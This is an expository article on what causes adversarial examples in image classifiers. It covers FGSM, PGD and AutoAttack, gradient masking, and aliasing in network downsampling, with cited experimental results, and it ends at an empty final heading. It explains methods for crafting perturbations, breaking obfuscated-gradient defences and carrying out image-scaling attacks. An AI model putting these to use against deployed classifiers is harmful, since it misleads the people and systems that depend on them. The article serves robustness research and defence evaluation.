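# What causes adversarial examples: aliasing, decision boundaries, softmax layers and the limits of adversarial training

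## What is an adversarial example, and what would count as its cause?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a classifier that was right about the original gets the altered version wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker adds a faint pattern of pixel changes to a photograph. A person sees the same picture as before, but an image-recognition network that had the right answer now outputs a wrong label such as "ostrich". *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave the effect its name, and researchers have since found it in essentially every neural network they have examined. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) notes that no explanation has won wide acceptance, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort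 and Ganguli, 2026) still calls the geometric reasons for the effect mysterious.

Proposed causes include the way networks shrink images as they process them, the closeness of class boundaries to ordinary images, the patterns networks learn in training, and the layer that turns scores into probabilities. Comparing these causes requires defining "small", "wrong" and "robust", which have technical meanings here.

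### Classifiers, budgets and margins

An image classifier takes an image, as a list of numbers $x$, and computes one score for each class. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so $x$ has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Most networks then apply the softmax function,

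$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}},$$

which turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, so that people can read them as probabilities. The softmax keeps the scores in the same order: the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. An L∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L∞. Image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the attacker may move every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Papers also write this budget as 8 or 0.031, depending on how they scale the pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation that uses the full allowance on all 3,072 values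 has an L2 length of about 1.74. An L2 budget of that size would also let the attacker change just three values from 0 to 1, which would exceed the L∞ budget.

Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$ that the classifier gets right. Then $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_i z_i(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon,$$

with all pixel values still between 0 and 1. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal, and the margin of $x$ is its distance to the nearest point of that boundary. So an image has an adversarial example within the budget when its margin is smaller than ε, and the search for a cause becomes a search for the reason why margins are so small.

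Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that have no adversarial example within the budget. Nobody can check every point within the budget, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives only an upper bound, since a better attack might fool the classifier on more images. They report a standard CIFAR-10 network that labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0% at a budget of 8/255.

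### How attackers find the perturbation

The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on image $x$ with label $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability $p_y$. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker with full access to the network (the "white-box" setting) instead holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

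The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1, so every pixel value changes by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear in the image, no other L∞ perturbation of that size could raise it more. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a single large step can miss the best perturbation.

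Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient at each of them:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, which clips each pixel value to within ε of the original. For an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places but with very similar losses, which led the researchers to conjecture that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better.

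PGD as usually run still misses some adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced two of its failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. They proposed AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD with different losses. Both start with a step of 2ε and halve it whenever progress stalls, resuming from the best point so far. The third, FAB, is a different kind of white-box attack. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times per image. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than published in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. They offered it as a minimum test for new defences,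 and it is still largely used that way.

The same search also sits inside the main defence, adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues state as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big).$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current weights, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. At each training step, the code runs PGD against the current network (seven steps of size 2 for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale), then updates the weights to classify the resulting images correctly. If this drove the worst-case loss to nearly zero for every image, no adversarial example would remain within the budget. It did not do so on CIFAR-10, where the trained network classified a little under half of the test images correctly under PGD.

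### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A low success rate for an attack can mean that the adversarial examples are gone, or that they still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them. The second case is called gradient masking, and it is easy to produce, even by accident.

The cleanest illustration comes from Croce and Hein. Multiply all the logits of a network by the same positive constant. The largest logit stays the largest, so every decision, every margin and every adversarial example is exactly what it was before. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, however, is

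$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i,$$

and both terms vanish as $p_y$ approaches one. Suppose there are two classes and the correct logit leads by 5, which gives a probability of 99.3%. Multiply by 100 and the lead becomes 500. The wrong class now has a probability of about $e^{-500}$, which a 32-bit number cannot represent, so the computer stores zero. The gradient is then zero as well, and PGD stays where it started. This is close to what Croce and Hein found in one published CIFAR-10 defence, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. When they divided the logits by a constant, PGD gave a much more accurate (and lower) figure. They also designed a loss in which the scale cancels out, the difference of logits ratio. It takes the lead of the correct logit over the best wrong one, divides it by the gap between the largest and the third-largest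 logit, and puts a minus sign in front, so that the loss rises as the lead shrinks. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the lead and the gap alike and leaves their ratio unchanged. One of AutoAttack's two PGD variants uses a version of this loss.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some of the seven contained a step with no usable derivative, some randomised the input or the network, and some chained so many computations that the gradient exploded or vanished. To attack the first kind, they ran the network normally in the forward direction but replaced the step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. To attack the randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random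 draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

They also listed five warning signs of masking:

- one-step attacks beat many-step attacks;
- attacks without access to the gradients beat attacks with access;
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

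Each of these should be impossible if the gradient attack is working properly, but the absence of all five proves little. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not catch every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complained in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive anyway.

A defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of that particular defence. Such attacks are hard to design well. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen of the published defences it examined, although nearly all of their inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one. The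 paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and on that view a good AutoAttack score is only a first step in evaluating a defence.

Much of the evidence about what causes adversarial examples comes from experiments in which someone changes part of a network and reports that robust accuracy went up. If the change also spoiled the gradients that the attack uses, accuracy may have gone up only because the attack got weaker, so the result isn't evidence about the cause.

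### How the phenomenon came to light

Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know whether networks are smooth, meaning that images very close to a correctly labelled image get the same label. For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier output $l$. They could not solve this exactly, so they used a general-purpose optimisation routine to minimise a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for label $l$. This method worked for every sample they tried, on classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), the photograph classifier AlexNet, and a large network trained on YouTube images.

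They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of such low probability that a test set practically never contains one. The pockets would still be so densely spread that one lies close to nearly every image, much as there is a rational number arbitrarily close to every real number.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) takes the analogy literally and builds a classifier that labels each number by its sign, but swaps the labels of the rationals. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability one, so this classifier passes every random test, yet there are mislabelled numbers arbitrarily close to every number. Pockets are therefore conceivable, but the account doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed only to the strong nonlinearity of deep networks.

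Goodfellow and colleagues had already found evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets. They moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction and recorded the logits. The wrong label persisted over a wide, unbroken range, whereas fine pockets would have made it change repeatedly. They attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of networks.

### What an explanation has to cover

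The pockets account failed partly because it left known facts unexplained, and any successor has to deal with the same facts.

Very small perturbations can change a classifier's output. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that a large network gave to a photograph by adding a perturbation of size ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of several of their classifiers to 0% with changes that averaged about 0.06 per pixel.

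Much larger random noise usually does not have the same effect. Szegedy and colleagues also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, more than fifteen times the size of those adversarial changes. The classifier still got 51% of the digits right, though a person could hardly read them. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed that if the decision boundary is nearly flat, random noise in $d$ dimensions has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the margin to change the label, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest route to the boundary. For CIFAR-10 that factor is about 55. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a linear example with 2,500 dimensions, where random noise must be at least 15 times as large as the worst-case perturbation to change the label.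 An attacker confined to a random subspace with only 1% of the dimensions can still succeed with a perturbation just ten times the margin, by the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule that Fawzi and colleagues prove for a subspace of dimension $m$.

Any proposed cause must be consistent with the fact that adversarial examples made for one model often, but not always, fool another. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on two non-overlapping halves of MNIST. Adversarial examples made for one network produced a 5.9% error rate in a network trained on the other half, and 43% when the distortion was scaled up to 0.1. Random noise of that size produced 2.7%. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a shallow softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they gave it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow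 (2016) tested attacks across different kinds of MNIST classifier. Decision trees misclassified between 47% and 89% of the examples made for other models, while the deep network misclassified between 1% and 38%.

Many kinds of model are vulnerable, including the logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers listed by Papernot and colleagues. These have no layers in common with a deep network and in some cases no gradients. Averaging models didn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an ensemble of twelve networks, which misclassified 91.1% of FGSM examples. (MNIST attackers usually have a larger budget, 0.25 or 0.3, because the digits are almost pure black and white and stay readable.) The range of vulnerable models is a problem for several of the proposed causes. For example, a mechanism that exists only in convolutional networks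 cannot explain why logistic regression is vulnerable, and at most makes some networks more vulnerable than they would otherwise be.

Gorton and Lewis add further items to the list, among them the noise-like look of the perturbations and the difficulty of adversarial training.

### Testing a proposed cause

Explanations that fit these facts are easy to construct in hindsight. Four tests separate the better ones from the rest.

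We can test whether a proposed cause is sufficient on its own by building a system that has it and little else. Goodfellow and colleagues trained plain logistic regression to tell threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25, so a linear rule with many inputs is enough to produce the weakness. This experiment doesn't establish whether the same cause operates in deep networks.

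Removing a proposed cause to see whether the weakness disappears is the most telling test when it succeeds, provided that the robustness survives an adaptive attack. A failure is harder to interpret, because if two mechanisms are each enough to cause the weakness, removing one changes almost nothing even though both are real causes. Sometimes nobody knows how to remove the proposed cause. Gorton and Lewis suspect superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap and interfere. They concede that they have no way to control superposition in a real network, so this test has not been done outside toy models.

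One test of a proposed cause is whether networks with more of it are more vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis varied superposition in toy models that squeeze 100 features into 20 hidden units by changing how rarely each feature occurs. Across 30 such models, vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from one dip. In 18 real networks, Salvatore and colleagues measured the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, and found that robust accuracy was lower where the dimension was higher. This correlation across trained networks doesn't show whether dimension affects robustness, robustness affects dimension, or training changes both. The influence can also run in both directions, as it did for Gorton and Lewis, who found that adversarial training reduces superposition.

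Finally, we should ask whether a proposed cause explains the wrong labels or only the high confidence in them. In the MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, FGSM at ε = 0.25 made an ordinary network mislabel 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. A radial basis function network, which gives high scores only near stored reference points, mislabeled 55.4%, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune" because their confidence is low when they are wrong, but by the definition used here they are not immune, since more than half of the labels were wrong. Low confidence is useful to someone who can discard doubtful answers, but a mechanism that affects only confidence doesn't move the decision boundary, so every adversarial example remains.

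## How can downsampling inside a network help an attacker?

Convolutional networks shrink an image as they process it. A typical CIFAR-10 network starts with a 32 by 32 grid and reduces it to 16 by 16, then 8 by 8, before classifying the image. Networks usually halve a grid by keeping every second value in each direction and discarding the rest. This distorts the signal unless the finest detail is removed first, and common networks skip that step. The distortion is called aliasing, and an attacker may be able to exploit it.

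### Spatial frequency and folding

Any row of pixels is a sum of waves with different spatial frequencies, where spatial frequency is the number of cycles a wave completes per pixel. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves make up edges and fine texture. The Fourier transform computes how much of each wave the row contains. In a two-dimensional image, each wave has both a horizontal and a vertical frequency.

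The fastest pattern a row of pixels can hold alternates at every pixel, which is half a cycle per pixel. The sampling theorem gives the general form of this limit. Samples taken at rate $s$ determine a signal uniquely if and only if the signal contains no frequencies at or above $s/2$, called the Nyquist limit. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, 2022) bases its account on this theorem. Keeping every second pixel halves the sampling rate, which lowers the limit from 1/2 to 1/4 of a cycle per original pixel.

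Waves above the new limit don't disappear. Take a wave $\cos(2\pi f n)$ and keep only the even positions, $n = 2m$. Then

$$\cos(2\pi f \cdot 2m) = \cos\big(2\pi (\tfrac{1}{2} - f) \cdot 2m\big),$$

because the extra half cycle per pixel adds up to a whole number of turns at every even position. So a wave of frequency $f$ and a wave of frequency $1/2 - f$ leave exactly the same values behind. A pattern at 3/8 of a cycle per pixel, which repeats every 2.67 pixels, becomes indistinguishable from one that repeats every eight. Engineers call this folding, since the upper half of the frequency range lands on top of the lower half.

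The extreme case, a pattern that alternates at every pixel, matters most to an attacker. For example, an attacker with a budget of ε = 8 can take a uniform grey row, in which every pixel has the value 100 on the 0–255 scale, and alternately add and subtract 8 to get 108, 92, 108, 92 and so on. The average brightness hasn't changed, and at a normal viewing distance the row still looks grey. But if the network keeps only every second value, the result is 108, 108, 108, a uniform shift of ε. This shorter row is identical to one sampled from a patch that really was brighter. If the network averages each pair of neighbours before it samples, every value returns to 100.

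The attacker can also make the shift vary along the row. If the strength of the ripple changes slowly, so that the perturbation is $\varepsilon s_n (-1)^n$ for some smooth pattern $s_n$ between −1 and 1, the surviving values shift by $\varepsilon s_{2m}$, which follows the smooth pattern. In two dimensions, where only one pixel in four survives, the attacker can add ε to that pixel and subtract ε/3 from each of its three discarded neighbours without changing the block's average.

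Averaging neighbours is a crude anti-aliasing filter. It multiplies a wave of frequency $f$ by $\cos(\pi f)$, so it removes the alternating ripple completely but leaves 38% of a wave at 3/8. It also takes 8% off a wave at 1/8, which the coarser grid could have carried perfectly well. Longer filters have a sharper cut-off, though Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba point out that any filter of practical size still trades some image quality for some protection. Even an exact cut-off in Fourier space leaves artefacts of its own, as Grabinski and Keuper (2023) found in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*

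### Which layers alias

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. The resulting grid of numbers is a feature map, and a layer usually produces many of them, one per channel. With a stride of one, the layer computes a value at every position. This can't cause aliasing, because the convolution strengthens or weakens the waves already in the input and creates no new ones.

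A convolutional layer with a stride of two computes a value only at every second position. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba split this operation into an ordinary convolution followed by plain sampling, which is the step that aliases. The remedy from signal processing is to blur between the two steps, regardless of what the convolution does. A network could also learn kernels that do the blurring, but ordinary training doesn't specifically reward that. Residual networks, a common design, have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. A shortcut around a layer with a stride of two needs the same stride, so it aliases too.

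Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small block. On the ripple above, the largest value in every pair is 108, so max-pooling also produces a uniform shift of ε. It does so wherever the blocks start, whereas plain sampling would give 92 if it kept the other half of the pixels. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba distinguish two sources of aliasing in max-pooling, the nonlinear maximum and the sampling onto a coarser grid. They treat the maximum as irregular sampling that picks one representative per block, and they blur both before and after it. They call this argument heuristic.

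The least obvious source of aliasing is the ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero and follows most convolutions. It leaves the resolution unchanged but creates frequencies that weren't in its input. Squaring is a simpler example of this effect. The square of a wave contains a wave of twice the frequency, since $\cos^2\theta = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2\theta$. Squaring a wave at 3/8 creates a component at 3/4, which is too high for the grid to represent, so it appears at 1/4 instead. A polynomial of degree $k$ multiplies the highest frequency by at most $k$. The ReLU isn't a polynomial, but a polynomial of degree four approximates it with a mean squared error below 1% on normally distributed inputs. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba therefore design their ReLU as if it multiplied frequencies by four. They enlarge the feature map, apply the function, then blur the map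 and shrink it again.

That calculation applies to typical inputs, which an attacker doesn't supply. If a feature map consists mostly of high frequencies, an aliasing error that is small in absolute terms can still be large relative to the remaining low-frequency content. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba concluded that blurring alone was not enough in an adversarial setting.

### An attack on a gradient filter

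To show that an attacker can exploit folding, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba attacked a toy system that computes an image's horizontal gradient (how quickly the brightness changes from left to right) and downsamples with a stride. They built the perturbation by hand, with ε = 16/255. The altered picture looks the same to a person, yet the output changes completely. In the Fourier transform of the input, the perturbation sits at the outer edge, far from the low and middle frequencies that make up most of a natural image. After downsampling, it overlaps them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba explain on their project page that the attacker uses the surviving pixels to control the output and the discarded ones to hide the change.

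As a simplified example, suppose a filter outputs $x_{n+1} - x_n$ and the network keeps only the outputs at even positions. On a flat row with grey level 100, every output is zero. Adding the alternating ripple with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale changes each kept output to (100 − 16) − (100 + 16) = −32. To produce the same outputs, a real picture would have to darken by 32 levels per pixel, going from white to black in about eight pixels. The outputs at odd positions are +32, which would show that the row is alternating rather than steadily darkening, but the sampling step discards them. Averaging neighbouring outputs before sampling brings the result back to zero.

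The example shows that aliasing can turn an invisible change into a drastic one in a single layer. A gradient filter assigns no class, though, so this isn't an adversarial example as defined earlier. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba note that their hand-built pattern resembles the perturbations found by gradient attacks, since both are invisible to people and both transform a network's feature maps. From this resemblance they conclude only that real attacks plausibly exploit aliasing.

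Real attacks are not limited to high frequencies, however. In *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules*, Grabinski (2025) computed the Fourier transforms of perturbations that AutoAttack made against CIFAR-10 networks. The perturbations against ordinary networks could lie at low, middle or high frequencies, while those against adversarially trained networks lay mostly at low ones. A low-frequency perturbation of the image passes through the first downsampling step without folding, so aliasing at that step can't explain why the attack works.

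### Attacks on the resizing step

A related attack happens before the image reaches the network. Most photographs are larger than a classifier's input, so software shrinks them first, and some resizing methods sample pixels without adequate filtering. An attacker can then change only the pixels the software keeps. If it keeps one pixel from each 8-by-8 block, the attacker can replace the entire resized image by changing one pixel in 64 of the original.

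These image-scaling attacks rely on the same folding, but they aren't evidence about networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba note that they work regardless of the classifier's architecture, and that the defence is a better resizing algorithm. The attacks may also change some pixels by far more than a budget such as 8/255 allows. And the classifier may not be making a mistake, since a person would give the shrunken picture the same label. The rest of this discussion concerns aliasing inside the network.

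### Sampling does not enlarge a perturbation

There is a limit to how much harm downsampling can do by itself. Let $\delta$ be a perturbation of a feature map and let $D$ be the operation that keeps every second value. Sampling is linear, so the change in its output is just $D\delta$, a subset of the entries of $\delta$. The largest entry of a subset can't exceed the largest entry of the whole, and the sum of squares over a subset can't exceed the full sum. Hence

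$$\|D\delta\|_\infty \leq \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{and} \quad \|D\delta\|_2 \leq \|\delta\|_2.$$

Downsampling changes the ripple's frequency without making the ripple bigger. The largest change to any entry stays at ε, and the L2 length falls by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ because half of the entries are gone.

Aliasing is less useful to an attacker than the ripple example suggests, at least if the sampling acts directly on the image. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker could instead brighten every pixel by ε. The surviving values would be the same, and averaging would offer no protection. A person might notice the brightening more easily, but the L∞ budget doesn't measure that. Aliasing does help the attacker under an L2 budget, because changing one surviving value requires changing only that pixel. If the network averages blocks of four pixels first, the attacker must change all four by the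 same amount to get the same effect, which doubles the perturbation's L2 norm. On this reasoning, anti-aliasing should help more against L2 attacks than against L∞ attacks, and the experiments that remove aliasing point the same way.

Convolutions change this because they respond more strongly to some frequencies than to others. In the gradient example, uniform brightening has no effect on the filter's output, since the differences between pixels stay the same, while the ripple produces the strongest response. The filter turns changes of ±ε into changes of ±2ε, which quadruples the sum of squares, and sampling then discards half of that sum. All of the amplification comes from the filter, but aliasing lets the amplified ripple pass as if it were a coarse pattern, when an anti-aliasing filter would have removed it.

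Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, analyse the two effects together. They treat the linear part of a strided layer as a transformation $\Theta$ and look for constants $A$ and $B$ such that

$$A\|x\|^2 \leq \|\Theta x\|^2 \leq B\|x\|^2$$

for every input $x$. The layer is linear, so the same inequality holds for a perturbation, and a perturbation's L2 length can grow by a factor of at most $\sqrt{B}$. Their estimates of the constants depend on quantities that they call aliasing terms. For $M$ one-dimensional filters with stride $d$, acting on a signal of length $L$,

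$$G_n[k] = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \hat{w}_j[k]\;\overline{\hat{w}_j[k - nL/d]},$$

where $\hat{w}_j[k]$ is the response of filter $j$ at frequency $k$ and the bar marks the complex conjugate. The term $G_0$ adds up how strongly all the filters respond to each frequency. The other terms measure how far the same filters respond to pairs of frequencies that fold onto each other. The estimates are

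$$A = \min_k \Big(G_0[k] - \sum_{n=1}^{d-1}|G_n[k]|\Big), \qquad B = \max_k \Big(G_0[k] + \sum_{n=1}^{d-1}|G_n[k]|\Big).$$

In plain sampling with a stride of two, a single filter passes everything unchanged. Both $G_0$ and $G_1$ then have magnitude 1/2 at every frequency, so $B = 1$ and $A = 0$. No perturbation can grow, and those confined to the discarded positions vanish. A filter with larger weights raises $B$ and therefore the possible amplification. Haider and colleagues prove that the layer can stretch all inputs by the same factor ($A = B$) only if $G_0$ is the same at every frequency and all the other terms are zero.

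They also calculated how much aliasing to expect before training. If the kernel length is a multiple of the stride, the aliasing terms of randomly drawn filters are zero on average, and with suitable scaling their variance is inversely proportional to the number of filters. Many image networks don't meet this condition because they use kernels three pixels wide with a stride of two. For a one-dimensional, single-channel layer of that kind, the formula gives an expected $G_1$ one third as large as the expected $G_0$, so some aliasing is present before training.

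Haider and colleagues tested their method on isolated linear layers, adjusting randomly initialised filters until $A$ and $B$ were practically equal. They left trained classifiers for later work. A smaller $B$ limits how far one layer can stretch a perturbation, but whether the perturbation then crosses a decision boundary depends on the rest of the network.

### Measuring aliasing in a real network

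Grabinski uses a different quantity, which she and her colleagues first published in 2022. It compares what a strided layer produces with what it would have produced without aliasing, in four steps:

1. Run the strided convolution as the network does. This turns a map of $2N \times 2N$ values into one of $N \times N$. Take its Fourier transform, $G_{s2}$.
2. Run the same convolution with a stride of one, so that the map keeps all $2N \times 2N$ values, and take the Fourier transform of that.
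3. Delete every frequency above the Nyquist limit of the smaller grid and reassemble the remaining low frequencies into an $N \times N$ transform, $G_{s1}$. This is the alias-free version.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two transforms (the L1 distance) and average over all $K$ feature maps:

$$AM = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \|G_{s1,k} - G_{s2,k}\|_1.$$

For the grey row with the ripple, the strided version has 108 at frequency zero and the alias-free version has 100, so the distance is 8, the size of the ripple. In general, the difference between the two transforms is exactly the content that folding has added. (The symbols $G_{s1}$ and $G_{s2}$ stand for transforms of feature maps and have nothing to do with the aliasing terms of Haider and colleagues.)

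A layer can have aliasing by Grabinski's measure even when Haider's aliasing terms are zero. Suppose one channel keeps the even pixels and a second keeps the odd ones. Together they preserve every pixel, $A$ and $B$ are both 1, and $G_1$ is zero because the two contributions cancel. But the ripple appears as a uniform +ε in one channel and a uniform −ε in the other, so Grabinski's measure is positive for both. A later layer can distinguish the ripple from real brightening only if it compares the two channels.

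The measure has weaknesses. Grabinski notes that the sharp cut-off in the third step adds ringing to the supposedly clean reference, and that the strided map can suffer from spectral leakage, in which energy spreads into neighbouring frequencies. The measure is also higher for textured images than for smooth ones, and for large feature maps than for small ones. It doesn't correct for scale, so multiplying a layer's weights by ten raises it tenfold, even if a later normalisation layer cancels the change. It also leaves out any aliasing the ReLU causes.

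Subject to those reservations, Grabinski found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of two architectures had much less aliasing than ordinary ones. The exception was the deepest downsampling layer of the smaller architecture, where aliasing was about equal. Because the researchers varied the training themselves, the results show that adversarial training reduced aliasing, but they don't establish that the lower aliasing made the networks robust.

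In a smaller experiment on MNIST, Grabinski trained networks that differed only in their downsampling method, which was strided convolution, average-pooling or max-pooling. Grabinski used three random seeds for each method and tested the networks with AutoAttack at ε = 0.3.

| Downsampling | Training | Aliasing | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strided convolution | ordinary | 8.9 | 0% |
| Average-pooling | ordinary | 18.5 | 0% |
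| Max-pooling | ordinary | 29.1 | 0% |
| Strided convolution | FGSM | 9.2 | 55% |
| Average-pooling | FGSM | 16.8 | 56% |
| Max-pooling | FGSM | 11.5 | 25% |

Among the ordinarily trained networks, aliasing varied more than threefold while robust accuracy stayed at zero. The attack budget may have been too large to reveal any difference. Among the networks trained on FGSM examples, average-pooling had the most aliasing but also the highest mean robust accuracy, the opposite of what we would expect if more aliasing simply meant less robustness. That ranking is weak evidence, because the standard deviation across seeds was 36 percentage points for average-pooling and 39 for strided convolution.

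Grabinski also trained a network without convolutions, so it had no strided sampling to cause aliasing. It had three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every value from the layer before, and about 40,000 parameters, roughly as many as the convolutional networks. It labelled 97.68% of ordinary digits correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. It was less robust than the convolutional network at small budgets and more robust above about 0.07, and both failed beyond 0.1. A fully connected network also compresses spatial information, and Grabinski cautions that nobody has a good way to measure aliasing there. Still, the result agrees with the earlier evidence from logistic regression that a classifier can be vulnerable without strided layers.

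The perturbations did look different for the two kinds of network. Those against the convolutional network were fine-grained and spread over the whole image, while those against the fully connected one were blocky and concentrated on the digit, where a person could see them more easily. Aliasing may help explain why attacks on convolutional networks look like faint noise, even if it isn't needed for an attack to succeed.

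## Does removing aliasing make networks robust?

Adversarial training reduces aliasing, but it may make networks robust in some other way. To test whether aliasing matters, researchers have to change it directly, change as little else in the network as possible, and then attack the network. Two groups have done this, and their results seem to conflict.

### Aliasing and the collapse of FGSM training

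Grabinski trained copies of PreAct-ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 with different methods. She measured their aliasing at an early downsampling stage and their accuracy under PGD attacks.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | PGD accuracy | Aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.29% | 0.00% | 12.12 |
| FGSM, full length | 90.85% | 7.05% | 9.31 |
| FGSM, stopped early by a PGD test | 80.16% | 39.76% | 6.14 |
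| FGSM, stopped early by an aliasing test | 82.91% | 52.43% | 5.78 |
| PGD | 85.06% | 56.37% | 6.30 |
| PGD, another schedule | 84.58% | 46.70% | 3.99 |

The first two networks have high aliasing and little robustness, while the other four have much less aliasing and are far more robust. Among those four, however, the most robust network has the most aliasing, and the one with the least aliasing is third in robustness. Grabinski also compared two ordinarily trained WideResNets (a larger architecture), one of her own and one from RobustBench, a public collection of tested models. Their aliasing differed, but both had a robust accuracy of zero. Her measure separates robust networks from vulnerable ones, but it doesn't rank the networks within either group by robustness.

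The second row of the table is the result of catastrophic overfitting. FGSM training takes little compute because it generates each attack in a single step, and for many epochs (passes through the training images) the network becomes more robust to PGD as well as FGSM. Then its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops towards zero, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. Grabinski sometimes calls this robust overfitting, a name that other researchers use for a slower decline. In her runs, this happened to the PreAct-ResNet-18 after about 180 epochs and to a WideResNet after 60 or 70.

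Aliasing jumped at the same moment in both networks and stayed high. The networks also became more confident, even in the wrong answers PGD induced. The jump is regular enough to use for deciding when to stop training. Grabinski's rule stops training when the aliasing in an epoch exceeds the median of the earlier values by more than 33%. In five runs, thresholds between 30% and 35% picked the same stopping epoch as a direct test with PGD, although she also used those runs to choose the threshold. The aliasing test took about 0.9 seconds per epoch and the PGD test about 1.3.

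Such an alarm works equally well whether aliasing causes the collapse or only accompanies it. The timing doesn't show which is true either, because both changes happen at almost the same point in training.

### Downsampling without aliasing

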